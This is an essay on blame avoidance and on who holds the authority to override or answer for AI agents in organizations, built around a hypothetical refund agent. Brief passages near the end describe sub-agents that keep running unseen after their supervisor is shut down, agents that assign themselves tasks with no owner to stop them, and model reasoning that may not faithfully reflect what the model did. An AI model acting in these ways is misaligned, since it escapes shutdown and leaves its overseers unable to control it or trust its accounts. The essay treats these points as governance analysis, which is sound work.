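# Blame avoidance and the authority to override AI agents in organizations

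## Blame, responsibility and control over AI agents

Blame avoidance is conduct meant to reduce the blame that a person or organization will bear, regardless of its effect on the outcome. Political scientists have studied it since the 1980s, mostly in government, where a minister may hand an unpopular decision to an independent commission, or an office may follow its rule book so closely that nobody has to defend a choice. Companies and public bodies now face a new version of the problem because they are using AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions over several steps, using tools such as databases, payments or code. Someone has to decide who may stop an agent or reverse what it has done, and who answers when it does harm. Often, the people deciding are those who might otherwise take the blame.

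One possible remedy is a law requiring organizations to record in advance a named owner who is answerable for each agent. Supporters expect named owners to take more care, while skeptics expect organizations to use them as scapegoats. Others would hold the organization itself liable. The disagreement is largely about how people behave when they expect blame, which is the subject of the older research.

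### What agents do and how closely people watch them

The term "agent" has no settled definition. According to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), agents usually plan, make decisions and act with some independence over multiple steps toward a user's goal. Organizations are increasingly adopting agents in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, plans a series of steps and uses software tools to carry them out. The deployer is the organization that puts the agent to work, whether it built the agent or bought it.

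The range of actions an agent can take is separate from its autonomy. The range depends on the tools and permissions that the deployer grants. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can choose how to reach its goal. An agent that can plan freely but can only read a few public documents may well do less damage than one that follows a strict script and can move money.

An agent's autonomy depends partly on its instructions and partly on how closely people are involved. IMDA distinguishes four degrees of human involvement, from most to least. In the first, the agent only proposes actions, and a person reviews and approves each one. In the second, the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and a person can pause the work or take it over at any time. In the third, it needs approval only at critical steps or after a failure, for instance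 before deleting a database or paying out more than a set amount. In the fourth, it needs no approval, and people observe and perhaps audit its actions afterwards.

A single product can apply different approval rules to different actions. Engineers at the Chinese technology company Tencent use a coding agent, CodeBuddy, that can read files without asking. It needs approval to change a file, and that approval lasts for the session. Approval to run an operating system command can be permanent for a project. Users and organizations can set the defaults for each project, with looser rules for a prototype and stricter ones where the agent can reach live systems or secrets. Whoever picks these settings decides who gets the chance to stop which actions, even though they may see the choice as only a software preference.

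The looser settings grow more tempting as agents take on longer jobs. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tracks this change using the time horizon, which is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured in the hours a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5, a model it added in August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 the same page carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR then had. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR cautions that a time horizon does not measure how long an agent can run alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster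 than people do.

This is awkward for a supervisor because an agent can do hours of human work in a fraction of that time, but fails about half the time on tasks as long as its model's time horizon. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained pieces of software, machine learning and cybersecurity work with clear criteria for success. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, so a time horizon is a poor guide to how an agent would handle, say, a disputed insurance claim. Still, the trend toward longer tasks is fairly clear, and IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale, so somebody has to choose which work people will check.

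### The right to override, the ability to override, and answerability

Job titles such as "agent owner" or "human in the loop" conflate three things that need separate names. Override authority is the recognized right to stop, refuse or reverse an agent's action. The practical ability to override requires information, time, skill and a working control. Answerability means having to explain an outcome and bear its consequences.

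Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to issue refunds. Company policy gives the right to halt the agent to the head of customer service, who sees only a weekly summary of its work. An engineer watches the agent's log as it runs and has the credentials to shut it off, but policy forbids engineers to interrupt a business process without a request. One Friday night, the agent starts paying the same refunds twice. The engineer notices but isn't allowed to stop it, and the head of customer service doesn't find out until Monday. The compliance manager who signed the approval form writes the explanation for the board, despite having had neither the right nor the means to stop the agent.

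Each component of the ability to override can fail on its own. Few people can review an action from pages of raw logs, so IMDA recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear. Someone who has an agent write software may lack the engineering skill to judge the code. The reasoning that a model writes out as it works may not faithfully explain its actions, so a reviewer cannot simply rely on it. Time matters most when an action is hard to undo. Once an agent has sent a message or permanently deleted a file, the right to reverse the action does very little good, and the reviewer would have had to stop it beforehand.

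A person with the information, time, skill and control to override an AI agent may still approve its action because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough scrutiny. A long run of good results makes this bias worse.

Answerability can fall on someone with hardly any control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position a moral crumple zone. A named-owner rule settles only who is answerable, and the owner named on the register may not be able to switch the agent off. The register may not even name a person. IMDA advises deployers to tie each agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent, and the last two don't identify a particular person to contact. An individual accountability regime goes further than a register. Its rules make identified people inside a firm personally answerable for defined areas.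 Britain and Australia have such regimes for banking.

### Why avoiding blame can matter more than earning credit

People may not compete for authority over a powerful new system. The classic reason for thinking so comes from *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), in which the political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. They do so because voters have a negativity bias, meaning that they are more sensitive to real or potential losses than to gains.

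Suppose a decision will either help or hurt the public by the same amount, and that voters, for illustration, weigh a loss twice as heavily as a gain. If the chance of success is *p*, the politician who makes the decision can expect to benefit only when *p* is greater than 2(1 − *p*), which means a chance of success above two thirds. A decision with a 60 percent chance of success would therefore help the public on average but hurt the politician who makes it. The politician's safest course is to let someone else decide or to make sure that no one has to.

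Weaver listed strategies that politicians use to avoid blame. They keep awkward choices off the agenda, leave decisions to others, find scapegoats, or support a position once it has become popular. They also give up discretion, even when keeping it would offer important chances to claim credit. Weaver's later work examined one example, indexation, in which a benefit rises automatically with inflation. A legislature that indexes pensions can no longer announce an increase every year, but it never has to vote on whether to withhold one.

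The argument concerns elected politicians and voters. A manager answers to other audiences (superiors, customers, regulators, perhaps a court), and some of them reward gains generously. A sales director whose bonus depends on revenue may be glad to take responsibility for an agent that brings in orders. The argument applies to a company only to the extent that the people who judge a manager punish a loss more than they reward an equal gain, which will differ between a hospital and an advertising firm.

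### What blame consists of and how people deflect it

Christopher Hood, a British scholar of public administration, extended the analysis from politicians to officials and organizations in *The Blame Game* (2011). Hood argues that blame requires people to perceive an avoidable harm and to perceive some person or body as responsible for it. Because both conditions depend on perception, a serious harm that nobody notices produces no blame, and neither does a flood that everyone attributes to the weather. People can also blame someone they wrongly believe was in charge.

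Hood grouped the ways of avoiding blame into three strategies. A benefits office worried about wrongly cutting off people's payments could use any of them.

A presentational strategy is an attempt to avoid blame by denying the problem, making excuses, reframing it, changing the subject or staying silent. The office might announce that the error affected very few families, or say nothing and wait for reporters to turn to other stories. This mainly makes the harm seem smaller, though a good excuse also makes the person responsible seem less to blame.

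An agency strategy is avoiding blame by deciding who formally holds a responsibility. The office might hire a contractor to assess claims, so that the contractor's name is on the letters. The target here is perceived responsibility. (The word "agency" is Hood's and has no connection with AI agents or with the law of agency.)

A policy strategy avoids blame through the choice of procedures and activities. For example, an office might replace its caseworkers' judgment with a fixed formula, so that no caseworker has a decision to defend, or it might drop the riskiest part of its service. The formula may reduce blame by making responsibility harder to see, and dropping the riskiest part may reduce it by removing the harm that part could cause.

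### Before the event and after it

Researchers also distinguish anticipatory blame avoidance, which happens before anything has gone wrong, from reactive blame avoidance, which happens once people are assigning blame. One can write the officeholder's expected loss as *p* × *q* × *C*, where *p* is the chance that a problem becomes a public failure, *q* is the chance that the failure then harms the officeholder, and *C* is the size of that harm. Beforehand, the officeholder can lower *p* by making the failure less likely or less visible, and can prepare to lower *q*. Afterwards, the officeholder can no longer change *p* and tries only to lower *q* and *C*.

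Agency and policy strategies belong mostly to the period before anything goes wrong, and presentational strategies to the public argument afterward. For example, an official who decides on early parole for dangerous prisoners can ask an expert panel for its recommendation and point to it later if a released prisoner kills someone. Setting up the panel after the killing would convince nobody. The drawback of preparing in advance is that an official who has handed a decision to others has a weak claim to the credit if it turns out well.

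Anticipatory blame avoidance takes foresight and the formal power to rearrange duties. Junior staff usually have less of both, so one would expect answerability to shift down an organization more easily than up, other things being equal. For AI agents, the opportunity comes in the weeks before deployment, when someone writes the approval form, sets the permissions and names the owner. Outsiders rarely see this work. Reactive blame avoidance leaves press statements and testimony, but scholars mostly have to infer the anticipatory kind from how an institution is structured, and an arrangement that worked perfectly would leave no scandal to investigate.

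### Many hands, and the trouble with reading motives

Responsibility can also be lost without anyone intending it. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the name "the problem of many hands" to the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. Part of the difficulty is practical, since an outsider cannot easily see who did what. The deeper difficulty would remain even with perfect records, because blaming a person normally requires that they had enough knowledge and control to prevent the harm, and in a large organization there may be no such person.

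Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, took up the problem in *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998), which describes four ways to assign responsibility: to the organization as a whole, to the person at the top, to all members jointly, or to each individual according to their contribution. The last option looks fairest but requires the most evidence about what each person did.

AI agents increase the number of parties involved. IMDA lists model developers, platform providers, toolmakers and the builders of the finished system, in addition to the deployer and its users, and warns that having this many parties can diffuse accountability. Several groups share the work even on a modest internal tool. PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, built an agentic application that drafts sections of internal reports. A use case owner is accountable for its responsible use and for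 ensuring that human oversight is in place. A technology risk team advises on controls. The firm's AI Factory designs, maintains and monitors the application, and the end users check and approve each draft.

The PwC allocation is a sensible division of labor, and clearer than most. But if a wrong figure got into a finished report, it could all be true that the end user relied on a draft that looked sound, the AI Factory connected a knowledge base that had passed review, the risk team had only given advice, and the use case owner never saw the draft. The allocation assigns the duty to check accuracy, but it leaves open whether the person with that duty had the time and the sources to catch the error.

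The people at PwC were not necessarily avoiding blame. The same caution applies throughout this subject, because observers attribute blame avoidance to conduct that often has other explanations. A board may have engineers supervise an agent because engineers understand how it works. An organization may choose fixed rules because they are cheap and treat similar cases the same way. A deployer may let an agent run without approvals because reading every request would cost more than the agent saves. Any of these choices might also protect somebody from blame, and the people who made them may not know how much that influenced them.

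Researchers have some ways of telling the motives apart. They can compare fields where failure brings heavy blame with fields where it brings little, to see whether protective arrangements are more common in the first. They can use records to trace an arrangement to the people who designed it. Within a single organization, they can check whether authority over an agent moved along with responsibility for it. Expertise is a good reason to make an engineer responsible for an agent and let them shut it down, but a much weaker reason to make them responsible without giving them that power. Such a split can result from carelessness as well as blame avoidance.

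## What the three strategies predict for AI agents

An observer can interpret almost any way of running an AI agent as blame avoidance, so Hood's three strategies are useful here only if they lead to predictions that could turn out false.

This section expands the earlier example of the refund agent. A retailer buys the agent from a vendor. The retailer's customers did not choose to deal with an agent. It reads their messages, checks their orders, and pays or refuses claims of up to $200 without human approval. For larger claims, it recommends a decision, which a night-shift reviewer confirms or changes. An executive sponsor won the budget for the project, and a product manager sets the agent's limits and permissions.

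One weekend the agent wrongly refuses 3,000 refunds. Earlier that week the vendor updated the underlying model, and the product manager's team reworded the returns policy that the agent consults. The reviewer confirmed 40 of the refusals. By Monday morning customers are angry and a reporter is on the phone, but nobody knows yet whether the model update, the reworded policy or the reviewer's confirmations mattered most.

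### Presentational strategies: user error or machine error

The most ambitious presentational strategy is to win the argument about blame. During the financial crisis of the late 2000s, Britain's opposition leader, David Cameron, wrote that the economy had become vulnerable under the Labour government. The prime minister, Gordon Brown, denied in another article that his government was to blame. Hansson (2016), in *Blame Avoidance in Government Communication*, broke both articles down into their claims. Brown argued in part that his government had limited capacity, which is an excuse based on lack of control.

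A quick apology can shorten the argument. After an ice storm in February 2007 left JetBlue passengers stuck on planes for hours, the airline's chief executive, David Neeleman, apologized publicly and promised compensation. Officeholders also change the subject. On September 11, 2001, a British ministerial adviser, Jo Moore, suggested to colleagues that it was a good day to release anything they wanted to bury. Officeholders may also keep quiet, as Uber did for about a year after hackers took the data of 57 million riders and drivers in 2016.

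People often use several of these defenses in sequence. *Confront or concede?* describes a "staged retreat", a pattern that Hood and colleagues identified, in which politicians first deny that a problem is severe, then deny that they are responsible, and then resist punishment. They concede more blame only when the previous defense fails. Officials' responses to failures in school exams in Scotland in 2000 and England in 2002 followed this sequence only loosely, and politicians in power-sharing systems may face different expectations from those in adversarial systems like Britain's. In a staged retreat at the retailer, people would first say that the problem affected a small share of customers, and would discuss whose fault it was only when that stopped working.

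An AI agent gives the speaker more possible explanations at that second stage. Hansson draws on the political scientist Deborah Stone, who sorted the stories people tell about the causes of harm. In a story of mechanical cause, people acted deliberately but something came between them and the outcome, as when a company blames technology for an airplane accident. In a story of inadvertent cause, people acted deliberately but did not intend the harm, which sometimes resulted from their own carelessness. Stone argued that speakers move the same event from one kind of story to another when it helps them. A speaker can describe the weekend as a mechanical story by saying "the model misread the policy" or as one of carelessness by saying "the reviewer failed to check," and both accounts are partly true.

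Each party has a different reason to prefer one of them. The vendor sells the same agent to other retailers, so admitting machine error could lose it many sales, while a finding of user error would lose it at most one customer. "User" is also a conveniently vague word, since the vendor uses it to mean the retailer and the retailer uses it to mean the reviewer or even the customer. The product manager, whose team reworded the policy, would rather focus on the model. A sponsor who told the board that the agent was reliable will find a careless reviewer easier to explain than a bad purchase, while one who already wants to change vendors will find machine error convenient.

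If speakers choose the label that harms them least, companies that sell AI should blame users more often than companies that only buy it, even when the incidents have similar technical causes. Amazon, which does both, attributed an incident involving its own coding agent to user error. The prediction would fail if sellers and buyers used the two labels at about the same rate, or if speakers regularly volunteered the explanation that harmed them more. Testing it requires an independent finding about the cause of each incident, because vendors with many inexperienced customers may actually see more user error.

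None of this changes who can stop the agent, at least at first, but the label affects what the retailer tries to fix. If the retailer settles on user error, it will probably retrain the reviewer or narrow the reviewer's discretion. If it settles on machine error, it will ask the vendor for a fix. Either way, no one has to revisit the sponsor's decision to let the agent refuse claims unsupervised.

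### Agency strategies: answerability moves, authority stays

Machiavelli advised princes to have others carry out unpopular measures and to hand out favors themselves. Hood's agency strategies mostly apply this advice to organizations, and the simplest is delegation. Britain's Child Support Agency collected maintenance payments at arm's length from the ministers responsible for the policy, using a computer system from the contractor EDS. The agency's chief executive, Doug Smith, resigned in November 2004 after the system's troubled launch, and a minister announced his departure to a parliamentary committee. Delegation can protect both sides. Hansson quotes a complaint by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, that ministers and civil servants could "duck and dive" behind one another.

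Reorganization can have the same effect after the event. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government renamed and then split up the Minerals Management Service, which had both collected oil royalties and policed safety. There was a good reason to separate those jobs, but the breakup also meant that critics could no longer direct their anger at the agency.

A partnership offers several targets for blame from the start. In *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, the British writer Dan Davies uses an example from Mark Bovens and Paul 't Hart, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. One can attribute the loss to engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol who ignored warnings about rubber seals in the cold, poor communication between Thiokol and NASA, NASA's change from stopping launches over any concern to stopping them only for a specific danger, or a space policy that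 rewarded a busy schedule. Davies thinks all four explanations can be true together. Which one a person chooses therefore depends a good deal on whom they want to hold responsible.

The prediction for the refund agent is that answerability will move down to the reviewer or out to the vendor, while decisions about budget and permissions stay near the top. The reviewer's job description would come to include "final decision" on large claims. The reviewer could change the outcome of a single claim but could not pause the agent. The vendor would be technically able to suspend the service, but its contract would forbid this unless the retailer asked. The sponsor, who was asleep when the refusals began, would keep the authority to shut the agent down.

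Whether answerability moves to the vendor or the reviewer should depend on the vendor's bargaining power. A small vendor that needs the contract may accept responsibility for wrong refusals, but a large one can hold out for its standard terms, and the reviewer is then easier to blame than the vendor.

The laboratory evidence for this kind of delegation is fairly good. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people 'pass the buck'* describes experiments by Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham in which people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice when choosing for someone else as when choosing for themselves. The choices ranged from business decisions to hotels and meals. The World Economic Forum's *Delegation dilemma* (2016) quotes the researchers as saying that people "fiercely defend their ability to make decisions" but hand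 off decisions that affect others.

The participants did not turn to delay or a coin flip in the same way, since neither would have relieved them of responsibility, and they delegated only to people who could take on that responsibility. In *Delegating Decisions*, Steffel and Williams found across eight experiments that consumers delegated difficult choices whether or not the other person had any expertise. They delegated because of the regret they expected to feel if they chose wrongly.

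An AI agent resembles the coin in that nobody can demand an explanation from it and then discipline it. If the results carry over, a manager who wants to be rid of an unwelcome decision will want a person or a company to answer for it, not just an agent, and won't much mind whether that person is qualified. This would explain why a reviewer might have final authority over claims but no training in how the agent works. However, ordering a stranger's dinner is very different from designing an approval process, and managers may see an agent as more responsible for a decision than a coin.

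Surveys of working managers are closer to the setting but less specific. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. They defined a decision as defensive if the manager passes over the best option for the organization in favor of one that protects the manager. On average, managers said that 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. Four in five reported at least one, and 17 percent said that at least half of their decisions were defensive. Managers at every level of the hierarchy reported defensive decisions. If anything, the figures are probably low, because people have reasons to underreport, and superiors who expected embarrassing answers may not have passed on the survey invitation.

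However, the figures cover more than blame. Of the examples managers gave, 35 percent were about avoiding conflict with peers or subordinates, and 19 percent were about giving in to pressure from superiors. One manager kept a senior colleague on the team to avoid a confrontation, despite expecting serious harm to the service. Another hired an internal candidate over a better outsider because superiors wanted it. Neither manager passed the decision to someone else. The survey is good evidence that managers will sacrifice the organization's interest to protect themselves, but much weaker evidence that they do so by making someone else answerable.

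The closest parallel to a vendor in the same article is the consulting firm that managers hire after they have decided on a plan, so that it can take the blame if the plan fails. The article presents this as a familiar practice but does not measure how often it happens.

In the survey, managers reported fewer defensive decisions in teams that responded to failure by looking for its causes than in teams that looked for a culprit. The correlation was moderate (−0.31), and because both measures came from the same questionnaire, it does not show which caused which. In *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) then ran a scenario experiment with 315 managers. Defensive decisions increased when low psychological safety (people not feeling safe admitting mistakes) was combined with low authenticity in a leader. In what they call a first estimate, the researchers put the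 opportunities the organization missed through such decisions at 10.8 percent of its annual revenue. So answerability for AI agents should move down or out more often in companies that look for culprits. If it moved just as often in companies that don't, blame would be a poor explanation.

Research on decision software offers some support. In *Computer Says No*, Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) observe that employees usually remain responsible for decisions after their employer introduces such software, although they had no say in adopting it and may only partly understand it. Employers also expect them to decide faster. The night-shift reviewer is in a similar position. The article is mostly a review, and the researchers developed its guidelines with the Vienna Chamber of Labour, which represents employees, so its attention to burdens on staff is unsurprising.

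However, Hajnal (2005), in *Bureaucratic incapacity in transition democracies*, describes Hungarian officials who avoided decisions by pushing them up the hierarchy. The reviewer could similarly escalate every doubtful claim until the product manager had a queue of thousands. Answerability should therefore move down only where the organization discourages escalation, for instance by setting the reviewer a target of 60 claims an hour.

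Executives don't always control agents' permissions, either. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten practitioners who govern AI in companies that are rapidly adding agents. Employees without technical training were building agents with simple tools, and the agents usually had the same access rights as the people who built them. An employee without access to health records could therefore get them by using the agent of a colleague who had access. In such a company, nobody senior decided on the agent's permissions. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells software for governing AI, so they have a commercial interest in the problem. But the mechanism is plausible, and it counts against the idea that executives carefully keep control over permissions.

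### Policy strategies: nobody has a decision to defend

Hood calls replacing judgment with fixed rules "protocolization". His list of such rules, which Hansson quotes, includes algorithms and computer programs, and he says these rules turn officials into "some approximation of robots".

Eau Claire County, Wisconsin, introduced COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk posed by offenders, for court decisions before and after trial. In *Blame Avoidance Strategies and the Use of Algorithms in Public Policy Decision*, Wenzelburger used documents and interviews with experts to find out why the program appealed to its users. The score gave them something to point to if their decision led to harm, and it reduced their uncertainty. They were open to using the program even when they did not fully know how it worked.

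At the retailer, the equivalent would be a rule that the agent must refuse every claim made more than 30 days after delivery and the reviewer must confirm those refusals. Nobody on duty could reverse a refusal for a customer who missed the deadline while in the hospital. Override authority would belong to whoever can rewrite the rule, presumably the product manager, who could use it only for future claims.

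In *The Unaccountability Machine*, Davies calls such an arrangement an accountability sink. A familiar example is the airline gate employee who tells a passenger that the flight is overbooked. The passenger can complain, but the employee didn't make the decision and can't change it, and the person who did make it will never hear the complaint. A chatbot that apologizes but has no power to reopen a claim would have the same effect at very low cost. Managers may build such sinks to protect themselves, but Davies thinks some are a by-product of making decisions on an industrial scale, because people cannot have the same relationship with a system that they have with another person.

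Paperwork should help to show whether the rule exists to protect staff from blame or to keep decisions consistent. If it exists to protect staff, the reviewer will have to explain every departure from the rule but will never have to explain following it. If it exists for consistency, the retailer should also examine a sample of the cases in which the reviewer followed the rule and the result was wrong. One-sided paperwork should be more common where mistakes attract publicity. Finding it equally often with agents that nobody outside the company will ever hear about would count against this prediction.

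Fixed rules can also bring blame on the people they usually protect from it. In June 2017, London parking wardens fined the owners of cars caught up in the London Bridge terrorist attack £130, and the public was furious that the wardens had not used their judgment. If a retailer's AI agent followed policy and refused refunds during a flood, the rule might attract more blame than it prevented. Companies will therefore probably suspend automatic rules in well-publicized emergencies and restore them afterward.

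Executives who buy AI agents do seem to like automatic rules. In a survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance, Elsayed and Jones found that 80.2 percent rated safeguards that automatically block an agent from violating policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1 percent said the same of audit trails. These are also sensible controls, so we can't tell from their popularity why executives want them.

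Another way to spread responsibility is group sign-off, which Hood calls herding. Part of the run-up to the 2008 financial crisis fits this pattern. Artinger and colleagues describe a manager who considers an investment overvalued but buys it anyway because everyone else is buying. Hansson found a milder form in the British government's 2014 guidelines for its communications staff. They treat employees as parts of collective bodies such as "government communicators" and "the department", which makes it harder to single one out for criticism.

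The retailer might require six departments to approve the agent before launch. Each could veto it at the monthly meeting, but none could do so on Saturday night. If the purpose is to spread blame, the retailer should require more signatures when a failure would attract more publicity, while the number of objections and changes stays about the same. The prediction fails if the extra signatories send plans back. Herding should also lead a nervous retailer to choose the vendor its competitors use, even if its own tests favored another.

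Hood also describes individualization, in which an organization leaves risks to the people exposed to them. When the British government ended most legal COVID-19 restrictions in England in July 2021, ministers asked people to use their own judgment about precautions such as masks. *Blame avoidance in hard times*, a study of how governments distributed blame during the pandemic, includes citizens among the possible targets. The retailer could use this strategy by having customers tick a box to accept that an automated system will decide their claim and may make mistakes. Customers could refuse only by giving up the refund, so their authority to override the system would exist only on paper. One would expect more of these notices without a matching increase in real alternatives, such as a button that sends the claim to a person. If companies usually added the button along with the notice, they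 would be sharing control as well as risk.

The last resort is to stop providing the service, which Hood calls abstinence. Some American physicians have given up risky procedures because they fear lawsuits. In *Defensive Administration*, Battini and Decarolis use the title phrase for officials who do nothing, or do something other than what would serve the public, because they fear a personal loss. The sponsor might take the agent off refunds for baby products, where a wrong refusal makes a good news story, and leave it running on furniture, where mistakes are larger but less newsworthy. Only the sponsor can authorize such a withdrawal, so the strategy keeps control at the top. Withdrawals should follow press coverage more closely than measured losses. If companies mainly withdrew agents where the losses were greatest, good management would be a better explanation.

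### Credit, profit, status, safety and neglect

In a review of Hood's book *The Blame Game* that shares its title, Boerbaitz objects that motives are hard to read. Hood answers that an arrangement can serve two motives at once. For example, an advisory board may shield a director and also give good advice. That is fair, but an explanation compatible with every motive can't be tested, so the rival motives have to lead to different behavior somewhere.

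Sponsors who delegate blame for an AI agent also give up credit for it, so where bonuses and promotions depend on visible AI projects, they should want their names on them. When sponsors remove their names would help show which motive is stronger. If they care mainly about credit, they would keep their names on an agent through an ordinary run of mistakes, as long as it was still saving money. If they care more about avoiding blame, they would put their names in the launch announcement and remove them from the records after the first public failure, even if the agent was still saving money.

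Profit alone, without blame avoidance, can explain missing reviewers. Suppose a human review costs $1.50 per claim, the agent gets 1 percent of claims wrong, each error costs the company the full value of the claim, and the reviewer catches half of the errors. Review then prevents an average loss of 40 cents on an $80 claim and $5 on a $1,000 claim. A company interested only in profit would review claims above $300 and leave the rest to the agent.

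If reviewers are too rushed to catch any errors, their review is worthless to a company that wants profit, but it still protects a manager from blame about as well as before, because someone confirmed the decision. Whether a company measures how many errors its reviewers catch, and what it does when they catch almost none, is therefore evidence of why it has them. A company that responds by giving them more time or abolishing the review probably did not employ them to take the blame.

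Managers may also want control for the status it brings. A product manager who enjoys being the person everyone must ask will keep override authority even if it means answering for the results. A rise in personal risk, for instance after a regulator fines an individual at another firm, would distinguish this motive from blame avoidance. Managers who fear blame should then argue that the authority belongs in another department, while those who value status should keep it.

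Companies sometimes leave agents without a clear owner through neglect rather than to avoid blame. The practitioners whom Elsayed and Jones interviewed worried about agents that kept giving themselves tasks and had no clear owner to shut them off. These agents often lacked an owner because the company had thousands of agents and no list of them. If neglect is the cause, ownerless agents should turn up throughout the company, including among those that summarize meetings and book rooms. It would be more suspicious if most of them were among the riskiest agents and the company kept good records of the harmless ones.

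Concern for safety is the hardest motive to distinguish from blame avoidance, because it also produces reviewers, fixed rules and sign-offs. The difference should show in how the company treats a mistaken intervention. Suppose the night-shift reviewer notices the odd refusals on Saturday and asks for the agent to be paused, but the refusals turn out to be correct. The pause stopped refunds for a night and led to several hundred complaints. A sponsor who cares mainly about safety will accept this as a consequence of having someone watch the agent, and may well let the reviewer pause it directly next time, while a sponsor who cares mainly about blame will want to know who authorized the pause.

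## The case for naming one accountable person

Supporters of a named-owner rule can accept most of these predictions. If people shift responsibility to suit themselves, supporters argue, the law should make an organization name the accountable person before anyone knows what will go wrong. The retailer would have to record before launch that, say, the executive sponsor answers for the refund agent. On Monday morning the sponsor could still blame the vendor's model update or the reviewer's carelessness, but could no longer claim that someone else was responsible for the agent. Britain's Senior Managers regime for banks is based on similar reasoning.

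### Why the name has to come first

The case is partly about incentives. An officeholder's expected loss from a public failure is *p* × *q* × *C*. Suppose the chance of a failure (*p*) is 10 percent, the sponsor has a one-in-five chance of taking the blame (*q*), and being blamed would mean losing the equivalent of $200,000 in pay and prospects (*C*). The expected loss is $4,000, so a safeguard that halves the risk of failure is worth $2,000 to the sponsor. If being on the register raises *q* to four in five, the same safeguard is worth $8,000. If getting the safeguard would take $5,000 worth of effort and favors, the sponsor would pursue it only if named.

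But hiding a failure also lowers *p*, so the same arithmetic makes hiding failures more attractive too. A named owner therefore shouldn't control the evidence. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a study for the Australian government, recommends logging every agent's actions and messages under an identity specific to each running copy. Such logs would help here only if someone other than the owner kept them.

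Supporters can find some support in *The Blame Game*, where Hood argues that blame is not all bad because it can help pin down responsibility. At the retailer, a product manager who fears being blamed for the vendor's mistakes will want it in writing that checking model updates is someone else's job. The person who manages the vendor will want the same protection from errors in the returns policy. Their motives are selfish, but their haggling could produce a clearer list of duties than goodwill would have. It could also leave a duty that everyone has refused, which a named-owner rule is meant to prevent by assigning any leftover duties to somebody.

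Braham and van Hees define two gaps in responsibility that naming one accountable person might close. In a responsibility void, several people's actions combine to produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. Responsibility is fragmented when different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. Both could have occurred during the retailer's weekend. The reviewer answers for confirming 40 refusals and the product manager's team for a badly worded policy, but perhaps nobody answers for the agent refusing 3,000 customers before anyone looked.

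Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, argued that personal responsibility deals with the problem of many hands better than blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone together. Thompson's causal and volitional criteria ask roughly whether a person contributed to the outcome and did so knowingly and freely. These criteria support holding individuals to account, but more than one person can meet them for the same outcome, and they would excuse an owner who could not have known about the problem. Supporters of naming one owner can reply that an owner who accepts a duty to watch an agent, and has the means to do so, contributes to the harm by failing to watch.

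### What an owner would do

A person who expects to answer for an agent has reason to ask how many refusals a day are normal and who could pause the agent on a Saturday. Acting on the answers costs money, perhaps for an alert when refusals jump and an engineer on call at weekends. The sponsor controls a budget, so naming the sponsor as the accountable person gives someone who can pay for these measures a reason to do so.

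Owners should also matter when an agent needs to be shut down. Reid and colleagues describe one way that an agent can end up with nobody to shut it off. A supervising agent starts several sub-agents, someone terminates the supervisor, and the sub-agents keep running unseen. They recommend shutdown signals that pass down automatically and time limits after which an agent stops. These work without a named person, which slightly weakens the case for naming one. But a time limit will sometimes expire in the middle of useful work, and then someone has to decide whether the agent is still worth running.

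Outsiders need to know whom to ask about an AI agent's actions. An organization may identify the agent at fault and still be unable to find the person behind it, because several people shared the agent's login or because the agent served many people without recording whose task it was doing. Reid and colleagues recommend linking each agent's identity to a named owner who oversees its configuration and behavior. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) quotes three British AI researchers who told their government that security controls "do not define who is responsible for an agent's actions".

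A customer whose claim was refused mostly needs a complaints desk that can reopen it. Naming one accountable person is probably more useful to a regulator or a court, which wants someone who can explain why the AI agent had the power to refuse claims.

### Room to decide and something to lose

The argument so far is that naming one person creates a useful incentive. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) go further in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, arguing that a public body is legitimate only if it can trace every outcome to people who have discretion and want to avoid punishment.

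Schmitz and Bryson begin with how bureaucracies control their officials. Officials give up some freedom to act on their own convictions in return for job security and little personal blame, as long as they follow the rules. This works because people mind losing rank, pay or liberty. An AI system has no such lasting aversion. Developers can build one that responds to penalties, but an operator can remove that response or erase the system's memory. Deleting a misbehaving agent may be sensible, but for Schmitz and Bryson it no more holds the agent responsible than swatting a fly holds the fly responsible. If people treat the system as responsible anyway, they create what Schmitz and Bryson call an ethics sink, a gap in responsibility that is hard to see because the system appears to fill it.

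The accountable person at the retailer should have both room to decide and something to lose. The product manager and the sponsor have both, which makes them better candidates than the night-shift reviewer, who could lose a job but has hardly any room to decide with a target of 60 claims an hour. That makes the reviewer a moral crumple zone. The AI agent has room to decide but nothing to lose, and pairing it with the reviewer does not produce a responsible person. Schmitz and Bryson observe that software tends to move discretion from many front-line officials to a few designers and analysts, which is a reason to name someone who sets an agent's limits instead of someone who handles its cases.

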